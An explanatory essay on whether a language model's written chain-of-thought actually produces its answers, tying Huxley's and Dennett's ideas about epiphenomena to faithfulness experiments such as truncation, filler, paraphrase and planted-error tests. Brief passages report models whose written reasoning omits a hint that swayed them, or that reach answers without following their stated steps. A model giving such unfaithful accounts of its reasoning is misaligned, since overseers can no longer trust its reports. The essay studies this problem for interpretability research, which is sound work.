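# Huxley's steam whistle and chain-of-thought: when a model's written reasoning does not produce its answer

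## Huxley's steam whistle, and how a language model writes out its reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text chain-of-thought, or written reasoning. It can run from a couple of lines to many pages, and it usually reads like the working that a careful student shows in an exam. Developers and users rely on it to explain why a model answered as it did, which assumes that the reasoning helped produce the answer.

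Suppose a multiple-choice question asks how long two pipes take to fill a tank together if one takes six hours alone and the other takes three. The options are (A) an hour and a half, (B) two hours, (C) three hours and (D) four and a half. The model writes ten lines in which it turns each pipe into a rate, adds a sixth and a third to get a half, converts the half back into two hours, checks the result, and writes "B". The ten lines may have produced that answer, with the model having none until it did the addition. But problems like this are common in the text used to train models, so the model may have settled on "B" as soon as it had processed the question. The ten lines would then only accompany the answer, though they could read the same as if they had produced it.

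*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on another way of explaining models in plain language, briefly explains why people took a model's written steps for the reasons behind its answer. Models that write out their steps get more questions right, and the steps look like actual reasoning. But when researchers later cut the text short or planted errors in it, the answer often stayed the same. Some researchers now call reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer "epiphenomenal", an old word from philosophy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), for example, looks for epiphenomenal reasoning by measuring how much each written step adds to the model's final answer. People regularly confuse the word's two meanings, and the debate over it goes back to a comparison between the mind and a steam whistle.

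### Huxley's frogs

Thomas Henry Huxley, an English biologist and prominent defender of Darwin, gave an address in Belfast in 1874, which he published as *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. René Descartes had held in the seventeenth century that animals are machines without consciousness. Huxley agreed that they are machines but thought they very likely feel. He reasoned that complex natural phenomena do not appear suddenly, so something simpler must have come before human consciousness. He wanted to know whether animals' feelings have any effect.

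Huxley's argument starts with injured people. A man whose spinal cord is severed in the middle of the back feels nothing in his feet and cannot move them at will, yet his legs draw up vigorously when someone tickles his soles. Damage to the front of the brain, however, abolishes consciousness. Huxley concluded that consciousness probably depends on the front of the brain, both in humans and in other animals with backbones.

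Huxley took this further with frogs. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and dabs acid on its side, the frog wipes the acid off with the nearest foot. If the experimenter holds that leg still, the frog eventually uses the other one. A frog that has lost the front two-thirds of its brain sits motionless until something touches it, but in water it "swims just as well as the perfect frog does". A frog that has lost only the foremost part will climb carefully over the edge of a slowly turning hand to avoid falling, and will jump around a book in its way. By Huxley's reasoning, none of these animals is conscious. He suggested that machinery that can do so much without consciousness might well do everything without it.

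Huxley was certain that changes in the brain cause conscious states, since anyone can confirm it by pricking themselves with a pin. But he saw no evidence that conscious states ever cause the brain changes that move muscles. He thought animal consciousness was a "collateral product" of the body's working, with no more power over it than a locomotive's steam whistle has over the engine. He also compared consciousness to the sound of a clock's bell, which has no part in keeping the time. He then extended the argument to humans, citing a brain-injured French sergeant who carried out elaborate actions in what looked like a trance. On this view, the feeling we call volition is a symbol of the brain state that causes the act.

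The frogs are weaker evidence than Huxley suggested. He admitted that nobody can prove the presence or absence of consciousness in any brain but their own. Even if the damaged frog is unconscious, its swimming shows only that a frog can swim without consciousness. An intact frog might still use consciousness to swim and have the other machinery only as a backup. The operation also removes brain tissue along with whatever consciousness the tissue supported. Afterwards, the frog no longer moves of its own accord and will starve rather than feed itself. We cannot tell from the experiment whether this is due to the loss of consciousness or the loss of tissue.

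The American psychologist and philosopher William James added, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), that arguments of this type work equally well in both directions. Huxley argued that since the spinal cord acts intelligently without consciousness, the brain doesn't need consciousness for its intelligence either. Other writers of the time started from the conscious brain and inferred that the spinal cord must be dimly conscious too. James could not believe that consciousness accompanies the brain's work so closely yet contributes nothing to it.

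### Dennett's two meanings

In "Qualia Disqualified", chapter 12 of *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that psychologists and philosophers were using "epiphenomenon" to mean entirely different things and that nobody seemed to care.

Psychologists, Dennett wrote, use "epiphenomenon" to mean a by-product with no function. In 1984, the psychologists Zajonc and Markus asked whether the lip-biting and foot-tapping of people who are thinking hard are part of the thinking or just accompany it. If they just accompany it, they are epiphenomena, even though they have effects, such as the sound of the tapping. Dennett's other examples include the hum of a computer and the shadow of a person making tea, which would show up on photographic film and very slightly cools whatever it falls on. Features of an object can also be epiphenomenal. A car's gear lever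 needs a certain length and strength, but it works equally well with a round, square or oval cross-section, so the shape of the cross-section is epiphenomenal. Dennett called this Huxley's sense of the word, and "steam-whistle sense" is a convenient name for it.

Philosophers mean something stronger: an effect that itself has no effects in the physical world. Dennett credits this strict sense to the British philosopher C. D. Broad. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), was in fact defining a doctrine, epiphenomenalism, and he broke it into four propositions:

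1. Some bodily events cause mental events.
2. No mental event helps to cause any bodily event.
3. No mental event helps to cause any other mental event.
4. It follows that bodily events alone cause all mental events.

Dennett's one-line version is slightly looser than Broad's definition, because it allows a feeling to cause a belief within a nonphysical mind, which Broad's rules out. Broad thought the doctrine logically possible but saw no reason to accept it.

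Anything epiphenomenal in the strict sense is also epiphenomenal in the steam-whistle sense, because a thing with no physical effects cannot have a function in an animal or a machine. But a thing with no function can still have physical effects. Foot-tapping, for example, may contribute nothing to thought and still make a noise that a microphone picks up. Dennett compared the difference between the two meanings to the difference between murder and death.

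Dennett thought the strict sense useless. No instrument could detect something without physical effects, and the world would go on in exactly the same way without it, so nobody could have an empirical reason to believe in it. If a man insists that his experiences have epiphenomenal qualities of this sort, the qualities did not cause him to insist, because insisting is a physical event. He would say the same words without them. Dennett invited readers to consider the hypothesis that each cylinder of a car engine contains fourteen gremlins that have no mass or energy and make no difference to how the engine runs, so that no evidence could favor fourteen over thirteen.

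The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), by the philosopher William Robinson, describes a reply available to defenders of the strict doctrine. Suppose one brain state causes both a pain and, a moment later, the words "I am in pain". The pain did not cause the words, but under normal conditions the speaker would not have said the words unless the pain had occurred, and perhaps that is enough for the speaker to know about the pain. This may explain how people can know their own minds, but it does not help an outside observer check whether the pain is there, and people who study language models are outside observers.

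Robinson's reply describes one cause with two effects, and this arrangement is more useful for the tank problem than the doctrine the reply defends. Broad illustrated it with a bridge. No bridge gets built unless somebody has first designed it and wanted it. The design and the wish may be among the causes of the bridge. Alternatively, an event in the brain may cause the bridge and also always produce the design and the wish. In both cases there is never a bridge without a design, but in the second the design plays no part in causing the bridge.

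To separate these possibilities, somebody has to interfere with one effect while leaving the common cause alone. Watching more bridges go up is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosophers of science Shapiro and Sober. The tail length of young mice comes from their parents' genes. Cutting the parents' tails does not change those genes, so it does not affect the offspring's tails.

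### What Huxley meant, and where the word came from

Dennett's name for the by-product sense does not fit Huxley very well. A real whistle warns people on the line and lets out steam that could have driven the pistons, but Huxley took from the comparison only that the whistle has no influence on the machinery. He wrote that the volitions of animals do not enter into the causation of their actions at all, which is a stronger claim than that volitions have no function. Foot-tapping may be useless, but it moves a foot, while on Huxley's account consciousness moves nothing in the body. Broad himself put Huxley on the strict side. In a 1959 remark reprinted in Bayne's *An Excerpt from C. D. Broad Defending Epiphenomenalism*, he equates epiphenomenalism with Huxley's "conscious automaton theory".

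It is less clear how firmly Huxley held the view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* reads him as a dualist who believed that mental events are nonphysical and cannot cause anything. Greenwood (2010), in *Whistles, bells, and cogs in machines*, doubts that he held this metaphysical position. On Greenwood's reading, Huxley made a limited, empirical claim about consciousness, not about mentality as a whole, and based it on animals and people who behaved purposefully while apparently unconscious. The essay's wording supports Greenwood on this point. Huxley repeatedly wrote that he saw "no evidence" or "no proof" that consciousness acts on the body, and he expressly declined to call himself a materialist. Still, even a cautious claim that consciousness has no effect on the body differs from Dennett's claim.

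Dennett also wrote that Huxley used the term itself, but this seems to be a mistake. Robinson searched the 1874 essay and Huxley's other published work for "epiphenomenalism" and did not find it. "Epiphenomenon" was a medical word, in use since at least 1706, for a secondary symptom that accompanies a disease. Klein (2019) concludes in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* that James, who had studied medicine, was apparently the first to use it in the philosophical sense. In 1890 James wrote that if the brain alone produces our actions, the mind is present only as an "epiphenomenon", an "inert spectator". Both encyclopedias credit his chapter with the longer word "epiphenomenalism", but he printed the shorter one. The "-ism" had appeared by 1893, with a hyphen, in the journal *Mind*. James introduced the word while attacking the idea, and his argument against it is the best-known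 argument from natural selection in this debate.

### How a model writes, and reads what it has written

Huxley's comparison is hard to apply to a language model because the text the model writes goes back into it, while the sound of a whistle goes off into the air.

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. When the model in the tank example gets to "B", its input is the question and all ten lines. It can therefore use the lines to compute "B", but it may also be able to compute "B" from the question alone.

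A language model has a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each word position, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer uses the activations of the layer below at the same position, and can also use that layer's activations from earlier positions. So when the model writes the tenth line of its reasoning, it can still use what it computed while processing the question.

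Within this process, however, information only moves up the stack. What layer 50 computes at one word can reach layer 51 and those above it at later words, but it can't directly reach layer 5. The only way back to the bottom is through the text. The last layer's output determines the probabilities, the software picks a word, and that word enters the first layer as input for the next position. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations at a single position consist of thousands of numbers. Still, writing out a result lets the model build on it. Once the model has written that a sixth and a third make a half, the first layers can use "a half" from the start of the next step.

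The model could therefore have reached "B" in two ways. In one, the written words carry the result of each step to the next, and without them the model would have answered differently or had to guess. In the other, activations from the question already contain the answer and shape both the ten lines and the "B", just as the brain event causes both the design and the bridge. The two might also combine, with activations from the question partly determining the answer and the written steps settling it.

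Even when the written steps affect the answer, it can be hard to tell at what point they do so. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) treats a model as a function that maps a question *q* and a series of written steps *s*₁ to *s*ₖ to an answer, and distinguishes writing those steps from reading the finished text. Its hypothesis is that a model reading a completed series of steps mostly follows an explicit statement of the answer, such as "the answer is B", and relies much less on the steps before it. Those steps may still have affected the answer earlier, while the model was writing them. In the tank example, the addition in line four may have produced the "two hours" in line seven, after which the final "B" depends only on line seven. An experimenter who changed line four and left the rest in place would then see no effect, but might see a large one if the model continued from the changed line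 instead.

Many recent experiments use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In mathematics, for example, the reward commonly depends on whether the final answer is right. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, a model can reach a right answer without following the reasoning it wrote, and rewarding only the answer does nothing to prevent this. Reasoning models put markers before and after their reasoning, so experimenters can insert the closing marker early, add a short phrase that calls for an answer, and see what the model would have answered at that point. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses this method sentence by sentence.

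Researchers can also examine the model's activations as well as its text. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the activations. Researchers might record the activations at the end of a few thousand multiple-choice questions, before the model has written anything, and train the probe to predict which letter the model will eventually give. If the probe does well on questions it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the coming answer. This does not show that the model uses that information, just as people can tell the time from the bell of Huxley's clock even though the bell does not help keep it.

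Researchers test whether the information matters by steering the model. They add a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations and watch how the model's behavior changes. The direction might be the average difference between the activations that precede a "C" and those that precede a "B". If adding it before line one makes the model write ten lines that end in "C", the activations at that point help determine the answer. Almost any direction will disturb a model's output if it is large enough, so careful researchers also try random directions of the same size.

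## What it would mean for written reasoning to be idle

### The sergeant's letter

The brain-injured sergeant in Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* is also a case study in how far a writer depends on the words already on the page. A bullet had fractured the left side of his skull in battle. For four years afterwards, he fell into an abnormal state every two to four weeks, for fifteen to thirty hours at a time. He walked about, ate and smoked, but he did not react to noise, smells or pins stuck into his body, and he seemed to see only what he was touching. Huxley retells the experiments that a French physician, Dr. Mesnet, performed on him in this state.

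The sergeant once began a letter on the top sheet of a stack of ten. After a line or two, Mesnet pulled the sheet away. The sergeant looked slightly surprised, then continued the letter on the next sheet as though it were the first. Mesnet kept removing sheets, so that the fifth held only a signature at the bottom. The sergeant then looked at the top of this otherwise blank page, moved his lips as if rereading the letter, and wrote corrections where the faulty words would have been. Huxley remarked that if the sheets had been transparent, a person could have stacked them and read a complete, corrected letter.

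Another time, while the sergeant was writing to his general to recommend himself for a medal, Mesnet put a screen between his eyes and his hands. He kept writing briefly, but the words became illegible and he stopped. When Mesnet took the screen away, he started again where he had left off. When Mesnet replaced the ink with water, the sergeant stopped, looked at his pen, wiped it on his coat, dipped it again and got no further.

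The missing sheets suggest that the sergeant did not need his earlier words to compose the later ones. He remembered the letter, including the position of each word on the page. The screen and the water suggest that he did need to see the marks as he made them. So whether he "needed the writing" depends on which part of the writing we mean and what he needed it for. The experiment also doesn't show what he did with an ordinary sheet of paper. He may have looked back at his earlier lines when he could, and relied on memory only when they were gone.

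This does not carry over exactly to a language model. The sergeant lost his sheets but remembered writing them. When an experimenter deletes a model's ten lines and runs the model again, this also removes the activations at those word positions, which correspond to the sergeant's memory.

### What "idle" means

Written reasoning cannot be an epiphenomenon in the strict sense that Dennett took from Broad, which requires that it have no effects at all. Even text that makes no difference to the answer goes back into the model as input, and a person may read it and act on it. Anyone who calls written reasoning epiphenomenal must therefore mean, in the steam-whistle sense, that it has no function.

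"Function" is ambiguous, so this section uses the narrower word "idle". Written reasoning is idle if it plays no part in producing the final answer, whatever other effects it has. The ten lines on the tank problem could be idle and still help a student who reads them.

As with Dennett's gear lever, one feature of a text can be idle while another is not. A model's answer might depend on the information that a sixth and a third make a half, but not on those particular words. It might also depend on the line with the addition but not on the line that checks the result.

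### Two paths to the answer

The question can affect the answer directly, through the activations it produces, or indirectly, through the text the model writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) separates these two effects using causal mediation analysis. The text is the mediator, the intermediate variable that transmits the indirect effect.

To measure the effect through the text, the experimenter keeps the question the same, swaps in the text that the model wrote for a different version of the question, and compares the probabilities of an answer:

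effect through the text = P(answer | original question, new text) − P(answer | original question, original text)

For the direct effect, the experimenter keeps the original text and changes the question:

direct effect = P(answer | new question, original text) − P(answer | original question, original text)

Zaman and Srivastava average both differences over many questions. In their experiments, the new version of each question is the original with a hint added.

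Suppose the new version of the tank problem has two pipes that each take six hours alone. Together they fill the tank in three hours, so the right answer changes from "B" to "C". The model writes one set of lines for each version, and the experimenter combines each question with each text. These numbers are invented:

| Question | Text | Probability of "C" |
|---|---|---|
| Original (six and three hours) | Original | 0.02 |
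| Original (six and three hours) | New | 0.62 |
| New (six and six hours) | Original | 0.22 |
| New (six and six hours) | New | 0.97 |

The effect through the text is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60, and the direct effect is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. Changing both raises the probability by 0.95, which is 0.15 more than the sum of the two effects, because the question and the text have more influence when they agree. An experimenter therefore cannot, in general, divide an answer into a percentage due to the text and a percentage due to the question.

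An effect of 0.60 shows that the text can strongly influence the answer, but not which words are responsible. The model may have copied "three hours" from the new text and ignored the arithmetic. The effect also does not show that the model needed any text to answer the original question.

### Four tests

Researchers use four main tests to find out what written reasoning contributes to a model's answer. In each, they change the reasoning, ask the model for its final answer, and compare that answer with the one from the normal run.

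- In the removal test, the experimenter deletes the reasoning or cuts it short.
- In the filler test, the experimenter replaces the reasoning with meaningless text, such as a row of dots.
- In the rewording test, the experimenter replaces the reasoning with a paraphrase that has the same meaning.
- In the substitution test, the experimenter replaces the reasoning with text that contains errors or argues for another answer, and checks whether the model's answer follows it.

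The length of the filler matters because a model runs through all its layers at every word position, so a longer text gives it more computation even if the words mean nothing. Replacing the reasoning with ten lines of dots removes its meaning but keeps the extra computation. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole text with a single "..." because their earlier work found that repeated filler gave less reliable measurements. This also removes nearly all the extra computation, so their version is close to a removal test.

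Together, the four tests can distinguish four cases. The table applies when the filler and the substituted text are about as long as the original.

| What the text does | Removal | Filler | Rewording | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither needed nor heeded | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Not needed, but able to override | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Answer follows the new text |
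| Needed as computation, whatever it says | Answer changes | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Needed for what it says | Answer changes | Answer changes | Same answer | Answer follows the new text |

Text that is neither needed nor heeded is the best candidate for being idle. If the model needs the text only as computation, its length matters but its content is idle. The rewording column is the same in every row, but the test is still worth running. If a faithful paraphrase changes the answer, the model may have been using something in the exact wording that a human reader would not notice.

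Suppose that, in the same tests, the invented model gives "B" a probability of 0.97 in the normal run, 0.90 with no text, 0.90 with ten lines of dots and 0.96 with a paraphrase. When the text about two six-hour pipes is substituted, "C" becomes the most likely answer at 0.62, as before. The model does not need the text to favor "B", but different text can change its answer. A researcher who ran only the removal test might call the text idle, while one who ran only the substitution test might conclude that the text produces the answer.

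Many experiments record only whether the model's answer changed, so a drop in that answer's probability from 0.97 to 0.60 would not count. Chance can also hide an effect, since a model that guesses at random among four options will repeat its earlier answer a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore need to test many questions, and the written reasoning may be necessary for only some of them.

A changed answer can also mislead, because the edit itself may disrupt the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a paraphrased step may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model may then behave unreliably whether or not it relied on that step. Similarly, a reasoning model that has almost always written pages before answering may do badly when its reasoning is deleted, even on a question it could have answered directly.

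### The backup-route objection

The most serious objection to the removal test is that a model can give the same answer without its written reasoning even if it normally uses that reasoning. The invented model gives "B" a probability of 0.90 without any text. But in the normal run it might have taken the answer from the words "two hours" in line seven, and worked directly from the question only when that line was missing. The text would then be unnecessary but not idle. The same objection applies to Huxley's inference from the frogs.

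Barez and colleagues give the square root of 144 as an example. A model might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a procedure for finding square roots, and match the problem to similar ones from its training, all at the same time. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning would block at most one of these routes.

This has been observed, at least for the parts inside a model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with seven billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs it produces for other prompts. Attention layers move information between word positions. A later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. Other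 late layers, which normally reduce support for the word the model ranks highest, reduced it less. For disabled layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer.

McGrath and colleagues use a simple formula to show how badly deletion can mislead. Suppose a system's output is y = x + f, where x is the part under test and f is a backup. In the normal run, x equals some value u and f is zero, so y = u and x supplies the whole output. If an experimenter sets x to zero and the backup rises to u in response, y is still u, even though x supplied all of it in the normal run. To measure x's contribution, the experimenter has to hold f at zero while removing x. The output then falls to zero.

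Later work describes the backup differently. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, the researchers changed it in steps, from its normal strength (+1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how other parts of the model responded. Those parts changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on in an emergency would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Of the 81 parts they examined downstream of the main neurons, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights, which always pull against the main signal and pull less as it weakens.

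If this is right, much of the apparent repair comes from parts that were already active in the normal run, so "backup" is a misleading word for them. Deletion still makes the main neurons look less important than they are. The experiments also suggest that changing a part by degrees is a better method than only removing it.

None of this shows that the same thing happens when an experimenter deletes written reasoning. McGrath and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues disabled layers and neurons within a single run of the network. Barez and colleagues extended the idea to text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) offers some support for this. It identifies internal features that matter both to a model's written reasoning and to its predictions. Disabling them had a similar effect on the answer whether the model reasoned in writing or answered directly. The two ways of answering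 may therefore share much of their machinery, which would make it easy for a model to use one in place of the other.

The objection does show that the text could have been in use even though the answer survived its removal, but it gives no reason to think that the text was in use. It is also much weaker when the substitution test leaves the answer unchanged, because a route that takes over when the text is missing does not explain why wrong text has no effect when it is present. A defender of the objection has to add that the model compares the text with its own direct calculation and discards the text when they disagree. That is possible, but it needs its own evidence.

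### Interfering without deleting the text

Researchers can also leave the words where they are and alter the activations at their positions. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, do this one layer at a time. They run a model with written reasoning and without it, copy activations from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning text, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. The score for a layer is:

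score = (text drop − control drop) / (text drop + control drop)

They set the score to zero if the control drop is larger or if both drops are tiny. If disturbing the text causes a drop of 3 units and disturbing the control positions causes a drop of 1, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A score near zero indicates what they call bypass, in which the answer depends little on the activations at the text's positions.

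On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, average scores for eleven models ranged from zero to 0.123. These low scores are poor evidence that the text was idle. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a model may read the text in its early layers and move the information to other positions. Disturbing the text's positions in a later layer then has no effect, even though the model has already used the text. Because of the control, the score is also zero if disturbing the text and disturbing the question each have an effect of 2 units, even though the text matters as much as the question. The results also list identical figures for two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, so one entry is probably a copying error.

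The backup-route objection also applies in part to this method, because the layers above the disturbed one are not held fixed and can compensate, as they did in the Chinchilla model. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to hold the rest of the network at its normal values, as in McGrath and colleagues' formula.

### Two notions of function

Dennett explained the steam-whistle sense by saying that foot-tapping plays "no enabling role, no designed role" in thinking. These two requirements match two notions of function that philosophers of biology have long distinguished.

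Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to. For example, the heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. The function depends on which capacity we are studying. A steam whistle contributes to a railway's capacity to warn people on the line but not to the engine's capacity to pull a train.

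The other notion concerns why the part is there. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives the philosopher Larry Wright's version, in which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses, so on this view holding up glasses is not a function of noses. The philosopher Ruth Millikan also ties function to history. What she calls a thing's proper function is, roughly, something its ancestors did that helps explain why there are more of them.

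The two notions lead to different conclusions when a part fails. A heart with a hole in it may not circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive. For Cummins, such a heart lacks the function of doing so, whereas on an account based on selection, it still has the function but fails to perform it.

The function of written reasoning can likewise differ from what it does on a given occasion. Suppose that training strengthened a model's habit of writing out its steps because the steps led to more right answers. On Wright's account, the function of the ten lines on the tank problem would then be to help find the answer, even if the model had settled on "B" before it began to write and the lines contributed nothing. Readers may also find the lines useful for checking the model, but that would not be their function if training never selected them for it, just as holding up glasses is not the function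 of noses.

Calling written reasoning "idle" means only that it does not contribute, in Cummins's sense, to the model's capacity to produce the final answer. The four tests suit this question because they examine what the text does in a particular run. They cannot show why the model writes such text, which depends on how its developers trained it.

### Idle and unfaithful

Idle reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are separate faults, though researchers often discuss them together. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reports what determined the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* counts an explanation as faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays. Reasoning is idle if it does not help produce the answer, whether or not what it says is true.

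Text can be active and still be unfaithful. Suppose someone adds a note to the tank problem saying that a professor favors "C". The model then writes ten lines with an arithmetic slip, reaches three hours and answers "C". The lines may well have led the model to "C", but they do not mention the note that produced the slip. Zaman and Srivastava found similar effects, in which text that never mentioned a hint still passed on part of its influence. Barez and colleagues similarly call reasoning causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, and note that causal reasoning can still leave out much of what happened inside the model.

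Written reasoning can leave something out and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a short text in ordinary language cannot report everything that happens across a network's many parallel computations, so any such text will be selective. They call a text incomplete if what it reports is true but it omits some of the influences on the answer. How much a text may omit before it misleads depends on what the reader wants to know. Omitting the professor's note would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose "C", but not someone who is only checking the arithmetic.

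Text can also be idle and accurate. While processing the question, the model might work out each pipe's rate, add the rates and arrive at two hours before it writes anything. If it then describes that calculation in ten lines, the description is accurate but plays no part in producing the answer. Some researchers' standards would class it as unfaithful. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance among their requirements for faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava's filler test classes a text as unfaithful if replacing it with dots doesn't change the answer.

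## Removing, damaging and rewording the written reasoning

### The 2023 experiments

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early versions of all four tests, and many later experiments adapt their methods. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their main model was a helpful chatbot with 175 billion parameters. It was not a reasoning model, and its written reasoning averaged only four sentences. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of its reasoning on each question.

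For the removal test, they cut each text before the first sentence and after every sentence, each time asking for an answer immediately. They summarized the results for each set of questions as an "area over the curve", roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the cutting points. A score of zero means cutting the text never changed the answer.

In the substitution test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the main model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the right answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence had 20% instead of 24%, the main model calculated 6%. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

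| Questions | Accuracy without text (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Score for cutting the text | Score for planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
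| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model gave a different answer with the written reasoning than without it more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by almost five points.

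In the rewording test, another model paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the main model wrote the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase all of the reasoning because its last sentences almost always state the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not make the model more accurate than giving it no reasoning at all.

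### Larger models

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often their answers differed with and without written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They suspected that the larger model could more often answer without the text. Tests on addition problems supported this, since answers changed less often with larger models on the same sums and with easier sums on the same model.

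Part of the difference may come from guessing. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three model families. A small model that tends to pick option A will give the same answer with and without its reasoning, so it appears to ignore that reasoning. Once Bentham and colleagues corrected for such preferences, small models appeared to ignore their reasoning much less.

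Xin's own experiment showed the opposite trend on a different kind of problem. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model must follow between 2 and 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with another and let the model continue. If the model relies on its text, its final answer should follow from the altered arrangement. It did in 16–18% of runs for Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, and in 97–100% for those with 14 billion.

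The smallest models often lost track of the letters even without interference, so they could not have carried the change through correctly. Xin also counted only the problems on which a model's own steps had been right. Among models that could do the task reasonably well, the larger ones still followed the change more often.

The two results are compatible because a larger model is better at using its written steps on problems that require them, and needs them less on questions it can answer directly. None of Xin's models could beat chance on problems with four or more swaps without writing out the steps. Xin tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters and turned off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning, so the experiment does not show what the largest reasoning models do.

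### Where the text states the answer

Damaging the reasoning may change the answer only because the damaged part states that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* tests this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A model with three billion parameters read each solution and gave an answer. Errors in the last third of the solution lowered its accuracy by 76 percentage points, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. But when the experimenter first removed the line stating the answer, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

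The same model was right 95% of the time when the steps were wrong but the last line was right, and only 40% of the time when the steps were right but the last line was wrong. But a much larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, was right 94% of the time with right steps and a wrong last line. It was right only 30% of the time from the question alone, so it was probably using the steps.

These models were reading other people's solutions, not their own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' test with planted mistakes is less vulnerable to the problem, because the model wrote its own ending after the mistake. Their removal test is more vulnerable, because cutting the last sentence usually removes the stated answer too. *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends that experimenters measure accuracy from the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and damage each part of the text in turn.

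### Scoring individual steps

In several recent experiments, changing one step at a time usually had little effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), damaging a single step lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or less on average. The loss reached 8.8 points, however, for one type of step on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another.

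The written reasoning as a whole can affect the answer even when removing a single step has little effect. If line four and line eight both establish that the tank takes two hours to fill, the answer may change only when both are removed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* calls reasoning "scaffolding" if the text as a whole greatly improves accuracy but its individual steps are interchangeable.

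Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score to deal with this redundancy. They took particular interest in "aha moments", where a model writes something like "Wait, let me check" and goes over its work again. To alter a step, they added or subtracted 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, or deleted the step if it had none. They then inserted the words "The final result is" straight after the step and recorded the probability of the answer that the model had given after its full reasoning. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

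effect with earlier steps intact = P(answer | intact earlier steps, original step) − P(answer | intact earlier steps, altered step)

effect with earlier steps altered = P(answer | altered earlier steps, original step) − P(answer | altered earlier steps, altered step)

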